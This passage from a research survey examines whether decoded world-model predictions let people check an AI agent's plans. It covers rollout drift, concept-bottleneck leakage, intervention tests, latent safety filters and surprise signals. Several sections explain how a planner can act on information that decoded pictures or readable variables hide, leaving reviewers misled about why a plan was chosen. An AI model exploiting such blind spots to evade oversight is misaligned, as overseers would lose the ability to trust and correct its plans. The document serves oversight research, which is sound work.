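In a task that required stopping at a goal, TI-JEPA finished 55% closer to the goal on Pendulum and 64% closer on CartPole than a model limited to one frame. A linear probe on the motion part reached $r = 0.88$ on Pendulum but only 0.30 on CartPole, where a larger encoder raised it to 0.91. On Reacher, the probe did no better than chance, and the predicted futures separated about twice as far as the real ones. Anyone reading the part labelled "motion" therefore still has to test whether it contains the true velocity.

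### How an agent succeeds with poor predictions

TD-MPC2 plans three steps ahead and uses its value head to estimate all later reward, so its predictions only need to be accurate for those three steps.

This helps explain why TD-MPC2 trained on images did much worse on two tasks after Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed its heads. Their replacement planner decoded each predicted state with a probe and chose the actions that brought the decoded state closest to the goal. Without a value head, it had to look 20 to 50 steps ahead to swing up a pole. Models trained on the true state could still do this, earning a reward of about 900, about the same as with the heads. Models trained on images levelled off at about 550 on Pendulum and 400 on CartPole. Both kinds of model succeeded on Reacher, which needs only one step of lookahead.

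Some of the drop in accuracy may come from the probe, which could misread predicted states that have drifted. This would still be a problem for a reviewer, who would use the same sort of probe to read the plan.

The experiment also shows that decoded pictures may cover only a small part of a plan. Even if all three of TD-MPC2's predicted states decoded perfectly, everything after the third step would be represented only by a single number from the value head, so no picture would show the robot breaking a vase at step 10.

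*Recovered or Memorized?* (Francisco, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 35 small TD-MPC2 models of a pendulum, trained under seven settings, could predict what would happen if the situation were slightly different. At ten steps, the models predicted the motion better than a program that looks up the most similar recorded situation and copies what followed, and the advantage was statistically clear in six settings. At 25 steps, they were not clearly better in any setting than assuming that the pendulum stays where it is.

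The researchers then changed part of the latent state to represent a different state of the pendulum and compared the predicted effect with the simulator's. At 10 and 25 steps, the average error was larger than the true effect in every setting, so predicting no effect would have been more accurate. They used unusual states and a linear readout, which may have understated the models' accuracy. In *Imagined Rollouts are Kinematic, Not Dynamic*, Schäfer, Moller and colleagues (2026) suggest a more general reason for such failures, which is that world models tend to continue a plausible motion without computing how forces would change it.

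### Does reconstruction make rollouts more accurate?

DreamerV3 was the only model in the main comparison with a reconstruction loss. Its CartPole rollouts from images were more consistent than TD-MPC2's but much less consistent than LeWorldModel's, so a reconstruction loss is neither necessary for consistent rollouts nor enough to guarantee them.

The comparison can't show whether the loss helps, because the three models differ in too many other ways. Their latent states have 1,536, 512 and 192 numbers. DreamerV3 predicts probabilities, so the researchers averaged 500 sampled futures before scoring it. LeWorldModel received larger images. Half of its training episodes also came from the same random procedure as the test episodes, while the other two models learned from their own play. LRC may also favour models that keep less information, because an encoder that records every wobbling grey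 box gives its dynamics model more to predict.

A fair test would train DreamerV3 twice, once normally and once with a stop-gradient before the decoder, and compare the two models' LRC and the accuracy of their decoded physical variables. Neither study did this, and Francisco and colleagues list a comparison with decoder-trained models as future work. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider present their results as counterexamples to the assumption that good control implies an accurate model, and don't claim that all world models fail this way. Their tasks are small and deterministic, so the results may not hold in random, partly hidden or much larger environments.

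### Training on the model's own predictions

If the problem is that models train on one step but plan over many, one remedy is to train on whole rollouts. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) adds a loss that compares every predicted state in a rollout with the encoding of the real frame. Zhao and colleagues varied the length of the training rollouts. In TwoRoom, with goals 100 steps away, the success rate was 32% after training on one step, 69% with five steps and 37% with ten, so longer rollouts were not always better. After rollout training, probes fitted to the predicted states recovered positions and angles more accurately at every horizon, though the gain was uncertain for the angle of the Push-T block. The bounding-box head in *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* also trains on predicted states, but with labels.

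None of these losses trains a decoder on predicted states. MuZero's decoder was trained on them, over five steps, but its pictures still blurred on longer rollouts. In *Rollout-Decoded Reconstruction for Long-Horizon Prediction in Latent World Models*, Shah and Shrestha (2026) extended this training to 128 steps. They tested it on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which produces chaotic waves, and measured how long a decoded forecast lasted before its error reached half the waves' normal variation. The extra loss raised this from 3.87 to 6.97 time units. It added no parameters and increased training time by 5 to 10%. It helped in all ten configurations they had chosen beforehand.

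This is the most direct evidence that supervising decoded rollouts works, but it comes from a single system whose full state the model could observe. A predictor with no latent state did equally well, at 7.00. On two simple control tasks, most of the advantage disappeared once both versions were trained for the same number of updates.

With the new loss, predicted latent states drifted slightly less. The decoder also made smaller errors at the same distance from the correct latent state (0.28 rather than 0.38 at one typical distance), apparently because it had learned to compensate for drift. A planner that compares latent vectors doesn't benefit from this correction, so overseers could see a picture that is more accurate than the prediction the agent acts on. Developers could guard against this by training a second decoder only on encoded states and looking for places where the two decoders'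 pictures disagree.

### Warning signs in a convincing picture

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) reviews methods for limiting accumulated error and concludes that several help but none eliminates it. A reviewer therefore needs a way to tell when a rollout has become unreliable, and its appearance is a poor guide. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) trained a model similar to Dreamer 4 on 200 simulated tasks and found that its rollouts stayed visually convincing as they departed from what really happened. In Pong, the ball could jump back into play after a point. When shown an unfamiliar maze, the decoder might place the player and goal correctly but draw the walls of a maze from the training data.

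The researchers propose three signals of rollout error that need no labels. The first decodes a predicted state, encodes the resulting picture and measures how far the new latent state is from the predicted one. The second repeats the prediction with different random noise and measures the disagreement. The third tracks how much the prediction keeps changing as the model removes noise from it. After the researchers adjusted for the amount of movement in the scene, each signal's rank correlation with rollout error was about 0.80 in magnitude over 9,000 held-out clips. The clips came from 200 tasks, so part of this correlation may only reflect that some tasks are harder than others.

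Hansen and Wang trace these failures mainly to limited training data. Even before the model had predicted anything, the quality of reconstructed images was about 17 dB on ten tasks absent from training, compared with 38 dB on tasks included in training. Adding fifty episodes of new data per task largely fixed this.

The decode-and-encode check should work best on predictions that look unlike anything in the training data. If a rollout wrongly shows the vase still standing, the decoded image looks ordinary, and encoding it again would give nearly the same latent state, so the check would miss the mistake. Repeating the prediction would reveal the mistake only if the vase fell in some of the repeats.

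## Does the planner act on the information that the decoder shows?

A decoded rollout can be accurate at every step without showing why the agent chose the plan. Reconstruction and auxiliary losses train the latent state to contain certain information, but they don't keep other information out or make the planner use the part that a person can read.

### Two plans with the same pictures

Suppose a robot has to carry a parcel past the vase to the door. The readable part of its latent state, $p$, records where the robot, the parcel and the vase are. The rest, $q$, records how firmly the gripper holds the parcel, which the camera can't show, and also contains a second copy of the robot's position. The decoder $D$ and the value head $V$ both receive the whole latent state, but after training the decoder's output depends only on $p$ and the value head's only on $q$. If $x$ is the observation and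 $G$ the return, the loss for these two networks is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert D(p) - x\rVert^2 + (V(q) - G)^2$$

Both terms can be close to zero. Neither connects $p$ to $V$, so training does nothing to correct the separation.

Plans A and B follow the same path, but the robot grips the parcel firmly in A and loosely in B. The decoded pictures are identical for both plans, but A's final state scores 0.9 and B's scores 0.2.

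| Change to the final states | Decoded pictures | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Identical | 0.9 | 0.2 | A |
| Swap $q$ between the plans | Identical | 0.2 | 0.9 | B |
| Edit $p$ in plan A so that the vase is broken | A now shows a broken vase | 0.9 | 0.2 | A |

Swapping $q$ reverses the planner's ranking, although the decoded image stays the same. Editing $p$ changes the image but does not affect the planner's choice. A reviewer who saw the intact vase and concluded that the planner was avoiding damage would therefore be wrong.

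If the decoder and the planner read separate copies of the robot's position, this could easily go unnoticed in ordinary use. The encoder computes both copies from the same frame, so the decoded picture and the planner's choice normally agree. In an unfamiliar situation or late in a long rollout, the copies may diverge, and the picture then shows one position while the planner acts on another.

Editing a final state tests only the value head. The dynamics model might also use $p$ to predict later values of $q$, for example if broken pieces on the floor would make the robot slip and lose its grip. A more complete test would be to edit an early state, rerun the rollout from there and check whether the planner's choice changes.

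### Three places for the readable variables

Most of the constraints described so far put the readable variables on a side branch. DreamerV3's decoder and the heads that predict a robot's joint angles take the latent state as input, but the planner never receives their output. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues point out in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) that editing the output of such a branch has no effect on the final prediction. If the planner receives both the branch's output and the full latent state, an edit can have an effect, but the old value may still reach the planner through the latent state.

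A bottleneck prevents the planner from using information that the decoder doesn't show. Koh and colleagues trained image classifiers that first predict named concepts, such as a bird's wing colour, and then predict the species from those concepts alone. In an agent with a similar bottleneck, the planner would receive only the readable variables.

Developers can also compute the planning cost from decoded values, as Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider did when they removed TD-MPC2's heads. If $g$ is the probe and $s^*$ the goal, the cost of a plan is a weighted distance summed over the rollout:

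$$J = \sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_j w_j\left(g_j(\hat z_h) - s^*_j\right)^2$$

Two plans with the same decoded values always have the same cost, whatever else their latent states contain. A reviewer can also see which variable made one plan cheaper than another. By contrast, LeWorldModel and *world2vec* (2026) rank plans by the distance between latent states, so unreadable numbers can decide the result. If the distance is squared and $p$ and $q$ are separate sets of numbers, it splits into

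$$\lVert \hat z - z_g\rVert^2 = \lVert \hat p - p_g\rVert^2 + \lVert \hat q - q_g\rVert^2$$

and a reviewer can at least calculate how much of the difference between two plans comes from the unreadable part.

When the planning cost uses a probe, a search over thousands of action sequences favours those for which the probe's errors lower the cost. The probe may therefore be less accurate on the chosen plans than its score on ordinary held-out data suggests.

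The three designs fail in different ways when the list of variables is incomplete:

| Placement | What it guarantees | Effect of an incomplete list |
|---|---|---|
| Side branch | The latent state contains the variables, to the accuracy measured | Performance need not fall, but unlisted information can decide the choice |
| Bottleneck | Information reaches the planner only through the readable numbers | Performance falls, or the numbers carry unlisted information |
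| Cost on decoded values | Plans with equal decoded values have equal costs | The planner ignores everything unlisted, such as the grip on the parcel |

Koh and colleagues measured how much the first two designs reduce the performance of image classifiers. One task was to identify 200 bird species using 112 attributes, and the other was to grade arthritis in knee X-rays on a four-level scale using ten clinical variables. They trained bottlenecks in several ways, including joint training, in which the classifier learns the concepts and the final answer together, and independent training, in which the final stage learns from the true concepts and never affects the first stage.

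| Classifier | Birds misidentified | X-ray grading error |
|---|---|---|
| No concepts | 17.5% | 0.441 |
| Concepts on a side branch | 16.2% | 0.425 |
| Bottleneck, joint training | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Bottleneck, independent training | 24.0% | 0.435 |

The bottleneck reduced accuracy little or not at all on the X-rays, but it did reduce accuracy on the birds, even though the full list of attributes is enough to identify every species. The loss can be much larger when the list is short. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, trained bird classifiers with only 22 attributes. A strict bottleneck identified 47.6% of the birds correctly, compared with 73.3% for a classifier that could also use 500 unlabelled numbers.

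### How a bottleneck leaks

Joint training gave better results on the birds than independent training did, perhaps partly because a jointly trained bottleneck can pass on more than the named concepts. Researchers call this leakage. Suppose the robot's planner receives a single number, the probability that the vase is upright. A reviewer would read both 0.97 and 0.93 as "upright", but the encoder could output 0.97 when the grip is firm and 0.93 when it is loose. The planner could then use a number that appears to concern only the vase to tell plans A and B apart.

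In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) tested predictors on the X-ray task with only one concept at a time. Averaged over the ten concepts, the error was 0.69 when the predictor received the concept's true value and 0.68 for an independently trained bottleneck. The jointly trained bottleneck had an error of only 0.47, close to the 0.42 it reached with all ten concepts. A single clinical variable cannot contain that much information about the grade, so the jointly trained model's predicted value must have carried something else.

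This can also happen without joint training. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) first trained a network to recognise handwritten fours and fives, using images that contained neither. They then froze it and trained a second network to tell from its two outputs whether a digit was odd or even. The true concepts were useless for this task, since both were always "no", but the second network was right 69% of the time instead of the expected 50% because the first network's probabilities varied with the shape of the digit.

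The same researchers also created a task with three independent yes-or-no variables, whose answer is "yes" if at least two are positive. When they left one variable out of the list of concepts, a network given the true values of the other two scored 0.875 on a scale where 1 is perfect ranking. A jointly trained bottleneck with the same two concepts scored 0.999, so its concept values also encoded nearly all of the missing variable.

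### Measuring the leak

An obvious measure is how far a model beats the best possible predictor that receives only the true concepts, which is how *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage. For the digits, this gives 19 percentage points. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure it separately for each concept. If $c_i$ is the true concept, $\hat c_i$ the predicted one and $y$ the final answer, their score is

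$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat c_i, y) - I(c_i, y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

Here $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the answer and $I$ is the amount by which knowing the concept reduces it. If the true condition of the vase gives no information about a plan's score, but the predicted condition removes 30% of the uncertainty about it, the leakage is 0.3. The benchmark *CBM-Bench* (2026) measures leakage the same way.

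Accurate concept predictions don't rule out leakage. Parisini and colleagues compared two classifiers of simple rendered shapes, trained with different weights on the concept loss. Both predicted every concept and every answer correctly. When they replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, one classifier still answered everything correctly, but the other's accuracy fell by 67 percentage points. The second classifier's final stage depended on tiny variations in the predicted values, which the true values of 0 and 1 don't have. A probe's accuracy on the readable variables would not have revealed any difference between the two classifiers.

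Removing concepts from the list increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons, and using a final stage too simple for the task increased it in seven of nine. Giving the concept loss more weight reduced leakage but didn't eliminate it.

A low leakage score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports leakage of 0.052 for an ordinary concept bottleneck and only 0.002 for a design called ECBM. ECBM scored so low because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts, so the concepts were clean but did not determine the answer.

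### Closing the leak or living with it

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) distinguishes a sufficient representation, which contains all the information about a concept, from a minimal one, which contains nothing else. Ordinary concept losses reward only sufficiency. Developers can push towards minimality by rounding each predicted concept to 0 or 1 before passing it on, so that the planner can no longer distinguish 0.97 from 0.93. Rounding suits yes-or-no variables better than positions and speeds, which need many possible values. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together carry a surprising amount of information about an image.

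Researchers disagree about what to do when the list of concepts is incomplete. Parisini and colleagues conclude that if no better list is available, the task is unsuitable for a concept-based approach. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that strict bottlenecks would then be too inaccurate to use, and that some leakage is benign. The proposed remedy is to replace all predicted concepts with their true values during training and add a loss if the final answer is then wrong. This teaches the final stage to respond correctly when somebody corrects a concept, and still lets it use unlabelled information.

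However, a person will rarely correct every concept. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, trained bird classifiers with this loss and corrected 50 concepts one at a time, in 512 random orders. In 91.2% of the orders, the classifier's expected loss was at some point higher than before any correction. Adding a training penalty for harmful corrections reduced this share to 51.4% and left accuracy at about 78%. The harm was small on average, but a theorem in the paper shows that it can be arbitrarily large even when a model is arbitrarily close to meeting Espinosa Zarlenga's conditions for benign leakage. One likely cause is that a partial correction creates a combination of concepts absent from training, such as a vase marked as broken with no pieces on the floor.

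Even benign leakage can hide from a reviewer why the planner chose a plan. The planner could respond correctly to every edit of the vase and the robot's position, yet choose between plans A and B based on the grip each one uses, which no readable variable shows.

### Evidence from agents

All of these leakage measurements come from classifiers, mostly image classifiers, which make one prediction per input. There is much less evidence for agents. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) leaves open whether more complex concepts would cause enough leakage in an agent to make the bottleneck pointless.

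*Prism* (2026) inserted a concept bottleneck into agents that play Go and found no measurable loss in performance. To test directly whether the concepts determined the moves, the researchers replaced the concept assigned to each of 500 positions with five alternatives and counted how often the move changed. In another test, they made the agent play a random legal move whenever one concept was active. For a concept active in 15.4% of positions, the win rate against the program GnuGo fell from 100% to 51.8%. The drop shows that good moves matter in those positions, but not that the agent relied on the concept to find them. Playing randomly in an equal number of other positions would be a useful comparison.

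Neither test measures leakage. To measure it, researchers could give an agent's planner the true variables from a simulator and check whether its choices or reward change.

### Editing a latent state and checking the physics

An intervention test changes one variable in the latent state, reruns the rollout and compares the result with what would happen in the environment after the same change. It should also show that the planner's choice changes when it should. The interventions on IRIS were limited because they showed only a change in output, which is weak evidence on its own.

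Francisco and colleagues used a simulator as the standard in their study of TD-MPC2 on a pendulum. Its motion follows

$$\ddot\theta = -\omega^2\sin\theta - \gamma\dot\theta + \kappa u$$

where $\theta$ is the angle, $u$ is the control the agent applies, and the three terms describe gravity, damping and control. The researchers first found the directions in latent space along which the encoder's output responds most to changes in the pendulum's state. They kept enough directions to explain 99% of this variation, and edited only that part of the latent state to represent a different pendulum state. If $\Delta y_k$ is the effect of the change in the simulator after $k$ steps and $\Delta\hat y_k$ the effect in the model, the relative error is

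$$\text{error}_k = \frac{\lVert \Delta\hat y_k - \Delta y_k\rVert}{\lVert \Delta y_k\rVert + \delta}$$

with a small constant $\delta$ to avoid division by zero. A perfect model scores 0, and a model in which the edit has no effect scores about 1. The averages for the seven training settings ranged from 0.84 to 1.05 after five steps, from 1.29 to 1.61 after ten and from 1.73 to 2.27 after 25.

The interventions therefore did not establish that the models had recovered the physics of the pendulum, but the score doesn't show what went wrong. A model in which the effect is in the right direction but three times too large gets an error of 2, and so does a model in which the effect is the right size but in the opposite direction. The first model would have learned something useful about the physics, while the second would be badly wrong.

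Besides the unusual states and the linear readout, the edits themselves may have made the models look worse, because they may create latent states that the encoder would never produce. The researchers acknowledge that the models could represent the relevant physics outside the edited directions. The study examined only the predictions and did not check whether the edits changed the actions that TD-MPC2 chose. A follow-up could use familiar states and record both the predicted motion and the chosen action.

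### Wouldn't a good planner use accurate information anyway?

One could reply that the separation of $p$ and $q$ is unlikely to survive training. If $p$ already contains the robot's exact position, a second copy in $q$ wastes capacity, and an efficient planner should use the copy in $p$. Espinosa Zarlenga argues similarly about classifiers that networks tend to learn simple solutions, and that using a concept where it is already encoded should be simpler than encoding it again elsewhere.

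The bird experiments test this. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five inputs with the largest weights in the leaky classifier with the five in a strict bottleneck. When training included substituted true concepts, an average of 4.3 of the five matched, nearly as many as between two strict bottlenecks trained from different random starting points (4.5). Without the substitutions, only 2.0 matched. Both versions had the labelled concepts available and were trained to predict the species accurately, so those two conditions were not enough to make the classifier use the concepts as a strict bottleneck does.

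The evidence from agents is mixed. TD-MPC2 could plan well using only the decoded physical variables when it had learned from the true state, but when it had learned from images, it could not do so on two of the three tasks.

Search can also hide errors in a planner's predictions. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) examined AlphaZero on tic-tac-toe, a game small enough to check every position. With search, AlphaZero quickly learned to play perfectly. Without search, its policy network played considerably worse, and its value head sometimes strongly predicted a loss in won positions. In some positions, the policy favoured the winning move while the value head predicted a loss. AlphaZero plans with the exact rules of the game, so a faulty world model can't explain these errors. Perfect play is therefore poor evidence that a planner's predictions are all accurate or that they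 agree with one another.

Developers could make the reply more convincing by adapting the substitution method to world models. They could change the robot's position in a simulator, compute the return from the changed state, and train the value head to predict that return when $p$ is edited in the same way. None of the agent studies described here tried this.

Even then, the reply would apply only to information that affects reward. If the robot loses no reward by breaking the vase, an efficient planner need not use the vase's condition, however clearly the decoder shows it. Editing the vase from intact to broken should then leave the planner's choice unchanged. The reviewer would learn from this result that the planner is not protecting the vase and that somebody has to check every plan for damage.

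## What have people been able to check with decoded predictions?

In the experiments that come closest to checking whether a plan would cause damage, a program, not a person, usually reads the predictions. Researchers who decoded whole scenes used the images mainly to explain what an agent had done. Researchers who used predictions to change an agent's actions needed only a few decoded positions or a single danger score.

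### Overhead maps of traffic

Chen, Li and Tomizuka (2020), in *Interpretable End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving with Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a car in the driving simulator CARLA to get through a town with 100 other vehicles. The encoder compresses images from a camera and a laser scanner into a latent state $z_t$. A decoder turns this into an overhead map $m_t$ of the road, the planned route, the car and the vehicles around it. The simulator supplies the correct map during training, and the loss for the world model is

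$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln p(x_t \mid z_t) - \ln p(m_t \mid z_t) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}}$ keeps the encoder's output close to the dynamics model's prediction. The map term is a kind of grounding that uses a labelled picture instead of a list of numbers.

Over 10,000 frames, the decoded maps differed from the correct ones by an average of 0.032 per colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1, which Chen and colleagues call high accuracy. However, leaving out a vehicle would add only 0.004 to this average if the vehicle covered 5 by 10 pixels of the 64 by 64 map and differed from the road in one of the three colour channels.

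The maps were more useful for explaining crashes. In one crash, the car hit another vehicle at an intersection. That vehicle was barely visible in the camera image and missing from the decoded map. In another, the map showed the other vehicle in its own lane when it was blocking part of the car's lane. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model made this mistake because almost every vehicle in its training data kept to its lane. An engineer could respond with a sharper camera and more varied training data. But these are only two examples, and an object missing from the decoded picture can still be present in the latent state, as MuZero's missing Breakout ball showed. It would help to know how often the maps also omit vehicles when the car doesn't crash.

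The map did not affect the car's decisions, because the driving policy takes the latent state as input and never receives the map. In these tests, the map showed the present, not a predicted future. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives no insight into how the car makes its decisions.

*Hierarchical End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) also uses decoded overhead maps to illustrate a driving system's decisions. After pretraining on nuScenes, a collection of real driving data, the system produced poor maps in the CARLA simulator. The maps became clearer after reinforcement learning adapted the network to CARLA, although the paper shows this only for a few randomly chosen frames.

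### Reading an agent's plan

Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested whether an agent's plans help predict its behaviour. They used Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets and can get a box permanently stuck. A separate network, the predictor, received the current state of the game, the agent's current action and some information from inside the agent.

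| Agent | How it chooses actions | Inside information for the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Tree search in a learned world model | The rollout that the search visited most |
| Thinker | Learns for itself how to plan with a world model | All rollouts and a summary of the search |
| DRC | A recurrent network that behaves as if it plans, without a world model | Its hidden activations |
| IMPALA | A network that does not plan | The activations of one late layer |

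A prediction counted as correct only if it got all of the agent's next five actions right. With 50,000 training examples, the predictor's accuracy for MuZero was 40% without the plan and 87% with it. Thinker's plans helped about as much, while the activations of DRC and IMPALA gave only a moderate improvement.

In the predictor's other task, which resembles checking on the vase, Chung and colleagues painted a random empty tile blue and asked whether the agent would stand on it within five steps. The color had no effect on the game. Plans from MuZero and Thinker made these predictions much more accurate. Activations from DRC and IMPALA did not help, probably because the tile didn't affect reward, so training didn't encourage those agents to represent it. The researchers had trained the world models behind the plans with an added loss for the difference between the predicted and the true board,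 which encouraged them to represent the tile. This loss did not make the agents play worse.

However, a rollout contains the planned actions as well as the predicted boards. The predictor could have produced the next five actions largely by copying them from the plan. Because the puzzle has no randomness, it could also have used those actions to compute where the agent would go. Chung and colleagues did not test the planned actions alone, so the predicted boards may have added little.

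They also tried a method that doesn't require the agent to have a plan. They ran DRC and IMPALA for five steps inside a separately trained world model and gave the predictor the result. With an almost perfect world model, this simulation predicted both the actions and the blue tile better than MuZero's or Thinker's plans did. But the world model has to generate the same kind of observations that the agent normally receives, which is difficult for camera images of real traffic.

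The researchers then made the world models worse by using a smaller network, replacing a quarter of the agent's actions with doing nothing, or displaying the player up to one step away from its true position. Action predictions based on plans generally lost less accuracy than those based on simulation. An agent tends to follow its plan even when the plan is based on bad predictions, whereas a simulated agent given a garbled board may do something it would never do in the real game.

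For the blue tile, neither method was consistently more robust. Example pictures from the damaged models suggest why. The small model pushed a box through a wall and lost the blue tile, and in the other two settings the player faded or disappeared. A plan can therefore still reveal an agent's actions after it has stopped revealing their effects. For example, a reviewer might correctly predict the robot's route past the vase but be wrong about whether the vase survives.

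### Would people do as well?

None of the experiments described here compares how well people judge plans with and without decoded rollouts, and good results from a trained predictor may not carry over to human reviewers. The predictor for MuZero learned from as many as 50,000 examples of the agent's behaviour, far more than a person reviewing a new robot will have seen. That person could also overlook a falling vase even in a perfect picture. Chung and colleagues cite a study in which people were better at predicting the performance of other people than that of an AI agent.

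An experiment could show reviewers the same plans as planned actions alone, as actions with decoded rollouts, and as actions with the true future frames from a simulator. If reviewers caught more harmful plans with decoded rollouts than with actions alone, the decoder would be useful. If they caught still more with the true frames, the difference would measure how many they missed because of errors in the decoded rollouts.

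The experiment should include some harmful plans that look safe when decoded, because a convincing picture might make reviewers more willing to approve them. It should also count false alarms, because Chung and colleagues warn that a wrong prediction of unsafe behaviour could lead somebody to shut down an agent unnecessarily.

### Using decoded positions to avoid collisions

A program can check every candidate plan against a rule that somebody has written down. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* tests this on the task where an agent moves a red ball to a target without hitting the other balls. LeWorldModel usually scores plans by their latent distance to the goal, which enforces the rule against collisions poorly because a near miss and a collision look similar and may have similar latent states.

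For this test, the researchers trained the auxiliary head to give the balls' positions directly and kept it for planning. If $\hat p_t$ is the decoded position of the red ball at step $t$, $\hat p_{t,j}$ that of another ball and $r$ the radius of each ball, the cost of a plan is

$$C = \lVert \hat z_H - z_g\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_{t=1}^{H}\sum_j \max\left(0,\ 2r - \lVert \hat p_t - \hat p_{t,j}\rVert\right)^2$$

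For balls with a radius of 3 pixels, the penalty before weighting is 0 if the centres are at least 6 pixels apart, 1 at a distance of 5 pixels and 9 at a distance of 3. The planner never receives the true positions of the balls during the rollout. With models trained on 50,000 episodes, the results were:

| Other balls | No collision, usual cost | No collision, with penalty | Success, usual cost | Success, with penalty |
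|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.0% | 99.0% | 95.1% | 97.9% |
| 3 | 86.0% | 92.9% | 63.6% | 66.2% |
| 5 | 79.8% | 90.6% | 63.7% | 65.3% |

Here the decoded output did change the agent's decisions. With five other balls, it prevented more than half of the collisions. Success rose much less because the agent stopped 13% farther from the target on average.

Even with the penalty, about one in eleven attempts with five other balls ended in a collision. The decoded positions may have been wrong, or the planner may have chosen a path with a small predicted overlap because it ended closer to the goal. Checking whether the balls overlapped in the decoded paths for those attempts would show which. A better decoder would help in the first case, and a larger $\lambda$ in the second. The paper suggests that the same method could keep objects within boundaries, but it tests only collisions.

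### A danger score from the latent state

Spilling the contents of a bag is hard to write as a formula, unlike distance, so *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) uses labeled examples instead. People or a simulator label images as safe or failed, and a small network $\ell$ learns to output positive numbers for the latent states of safe images and negative numbers for those of failures.

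This network recognises a failure only once it has happened. To recognise one that has become unavoidable, the researchers train a second network $V$ inside the world model to satisfy, approximately,

$$V(z) = \min\left\{\ell(z),\ \max_a \mathbb{E}\left[V(\hat z')\right]\right\}$$

where $\hat z'$ is the predicted state after action $a$. Suppose the vase is tipping over and the robot can no longer catch it. The vase is still whole, so $\ell$ is positive, but every action leads to a broken vase, so $V$ is negative. Before the robot acts, a safety filter predicts the next latent state and computes $V$. If the score is too low, the filter replaces the action with the one that a separate safety policy chooses to keep $V$ as high as possible.

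Nakamura and colleagues first tested the filter on a simulated car that has to avoid an obstacle, where they could calculate exactly which situations were still safe. They used 250 starting points from which a perfect controller could avoid a collision. The filter's safety policy, which used images, succeeded from 240 of them, and a similar policy with access to the true state succeeded from 246.

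In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It was allowed to touch and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over. In one example, $\ell$ detected the failure at step 28, when the blocks had fallen, while $V$ detected it at step 14, when they began to tip. The next table shows the results of 50 attempts with each controller. SQRL is a rival filter that estimates the risk of a future failure.

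| Controller | Safe success | Red block knocked over | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 alone | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| With SQRL, higher risk allowed | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| With SQRL, lower risk allowed | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| With the latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The reduction from 36% to 20% amounts to eight attempts, so chance could explain part of it.

The same method worked on a real robot arm that picked up an open bag of Skittles. A policy that had learned from demonstrations with a sealed bag spilled sweets in 11 of 15 attempts. With the filter, it spilled sweets in four, and in three of those only one sweet fell out. The filter did not obstruct a well-trained policy, which spilled one sweet in 15 attempts both with and without it. When a person controlled the arm remotely, the filter blocked a sharp pull on the closed end of the bag but allowed a lift by the open end.

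The filter changes decisions without decoding a picture. The researchers show an imagined spill as an image, but only as an illustration. Since $\ell$ is in effect a probe with one output, it needs the latent state to contain the relevant information. Someone supervising the robot would learn that the filter had intervened, but would have to decode the predicted state to find out what it had prevented.

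This kind of filter also needs examples of failure. The training data for the Skittles task included 150 demonstrations in which the candy spilled, and a vase filter would need images of broken vases. The developers would have to train $V$ again for each new kind of harm.

The filter can fail on unfamiliar objects even when the encoder handles them well. It prevented spills from green and purple Skittles bags, which were not in its training data, but failed with bags of M&M's, which are stiffer. With one of these bags, it started to intervene before the spill, but too late to prevent it. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the encoder captured the similarity between the bags, while the dynamics model had only learned how Skittles bags move. If so, a decoded picture of the current state could look right even when the filter's decision was wrong.

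### Surprise signals

The simplest check compares the latent state the model predicted with the encoding of the frame that arrives, and a large difference counts as surprise. This requires neither a decoder nor labels. Maes and colleagues tested LeWorldModel this way in TwoRoom, Push-T and OGBench-Cube. Partway through an episode, they either changed an object's colour or teleported objects to random positions.

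Teleportation raised surprise significantly in all three environments ($p < 0.01$). Colour changes had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. PLDM (an older JEPA) and DINO-WM responded to both kinds of change in TwoRoom and Push-T, but neither responded reliably in OGBench-Cube.

Maes and colleagues think LeWorldModel's results suggest that it is more sensitive to physical changes than to visual ones. This is useful when colour is irrelevant, but such a model could miss a warning light turning red. Surprise depends on what the latent state contains, so if an intact vase and a broken one share a latent state, breaking the vase causes no surprise.

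Surprise also can't replace a review of the plan. It can be measured only after the real frame arrives, when the vase may already be broken, and it stays low if the robot breaks the vase as the model predicted. High surprise is still a good reason to stop the robot, because it can mean that the model's predictions have become unreliable.

### From a readable state to a proof

All these checks can miss cases. Formal verification aims to prove that a property, such as "the arm never touches the vase", holds for every starting state in a given set. Peper and colleagues describe a way to do this for a controller that uses camera images. A generator produces the images that could arise from each physical state, and a verifier then calculates how the controller could respond to them and which states could follow.

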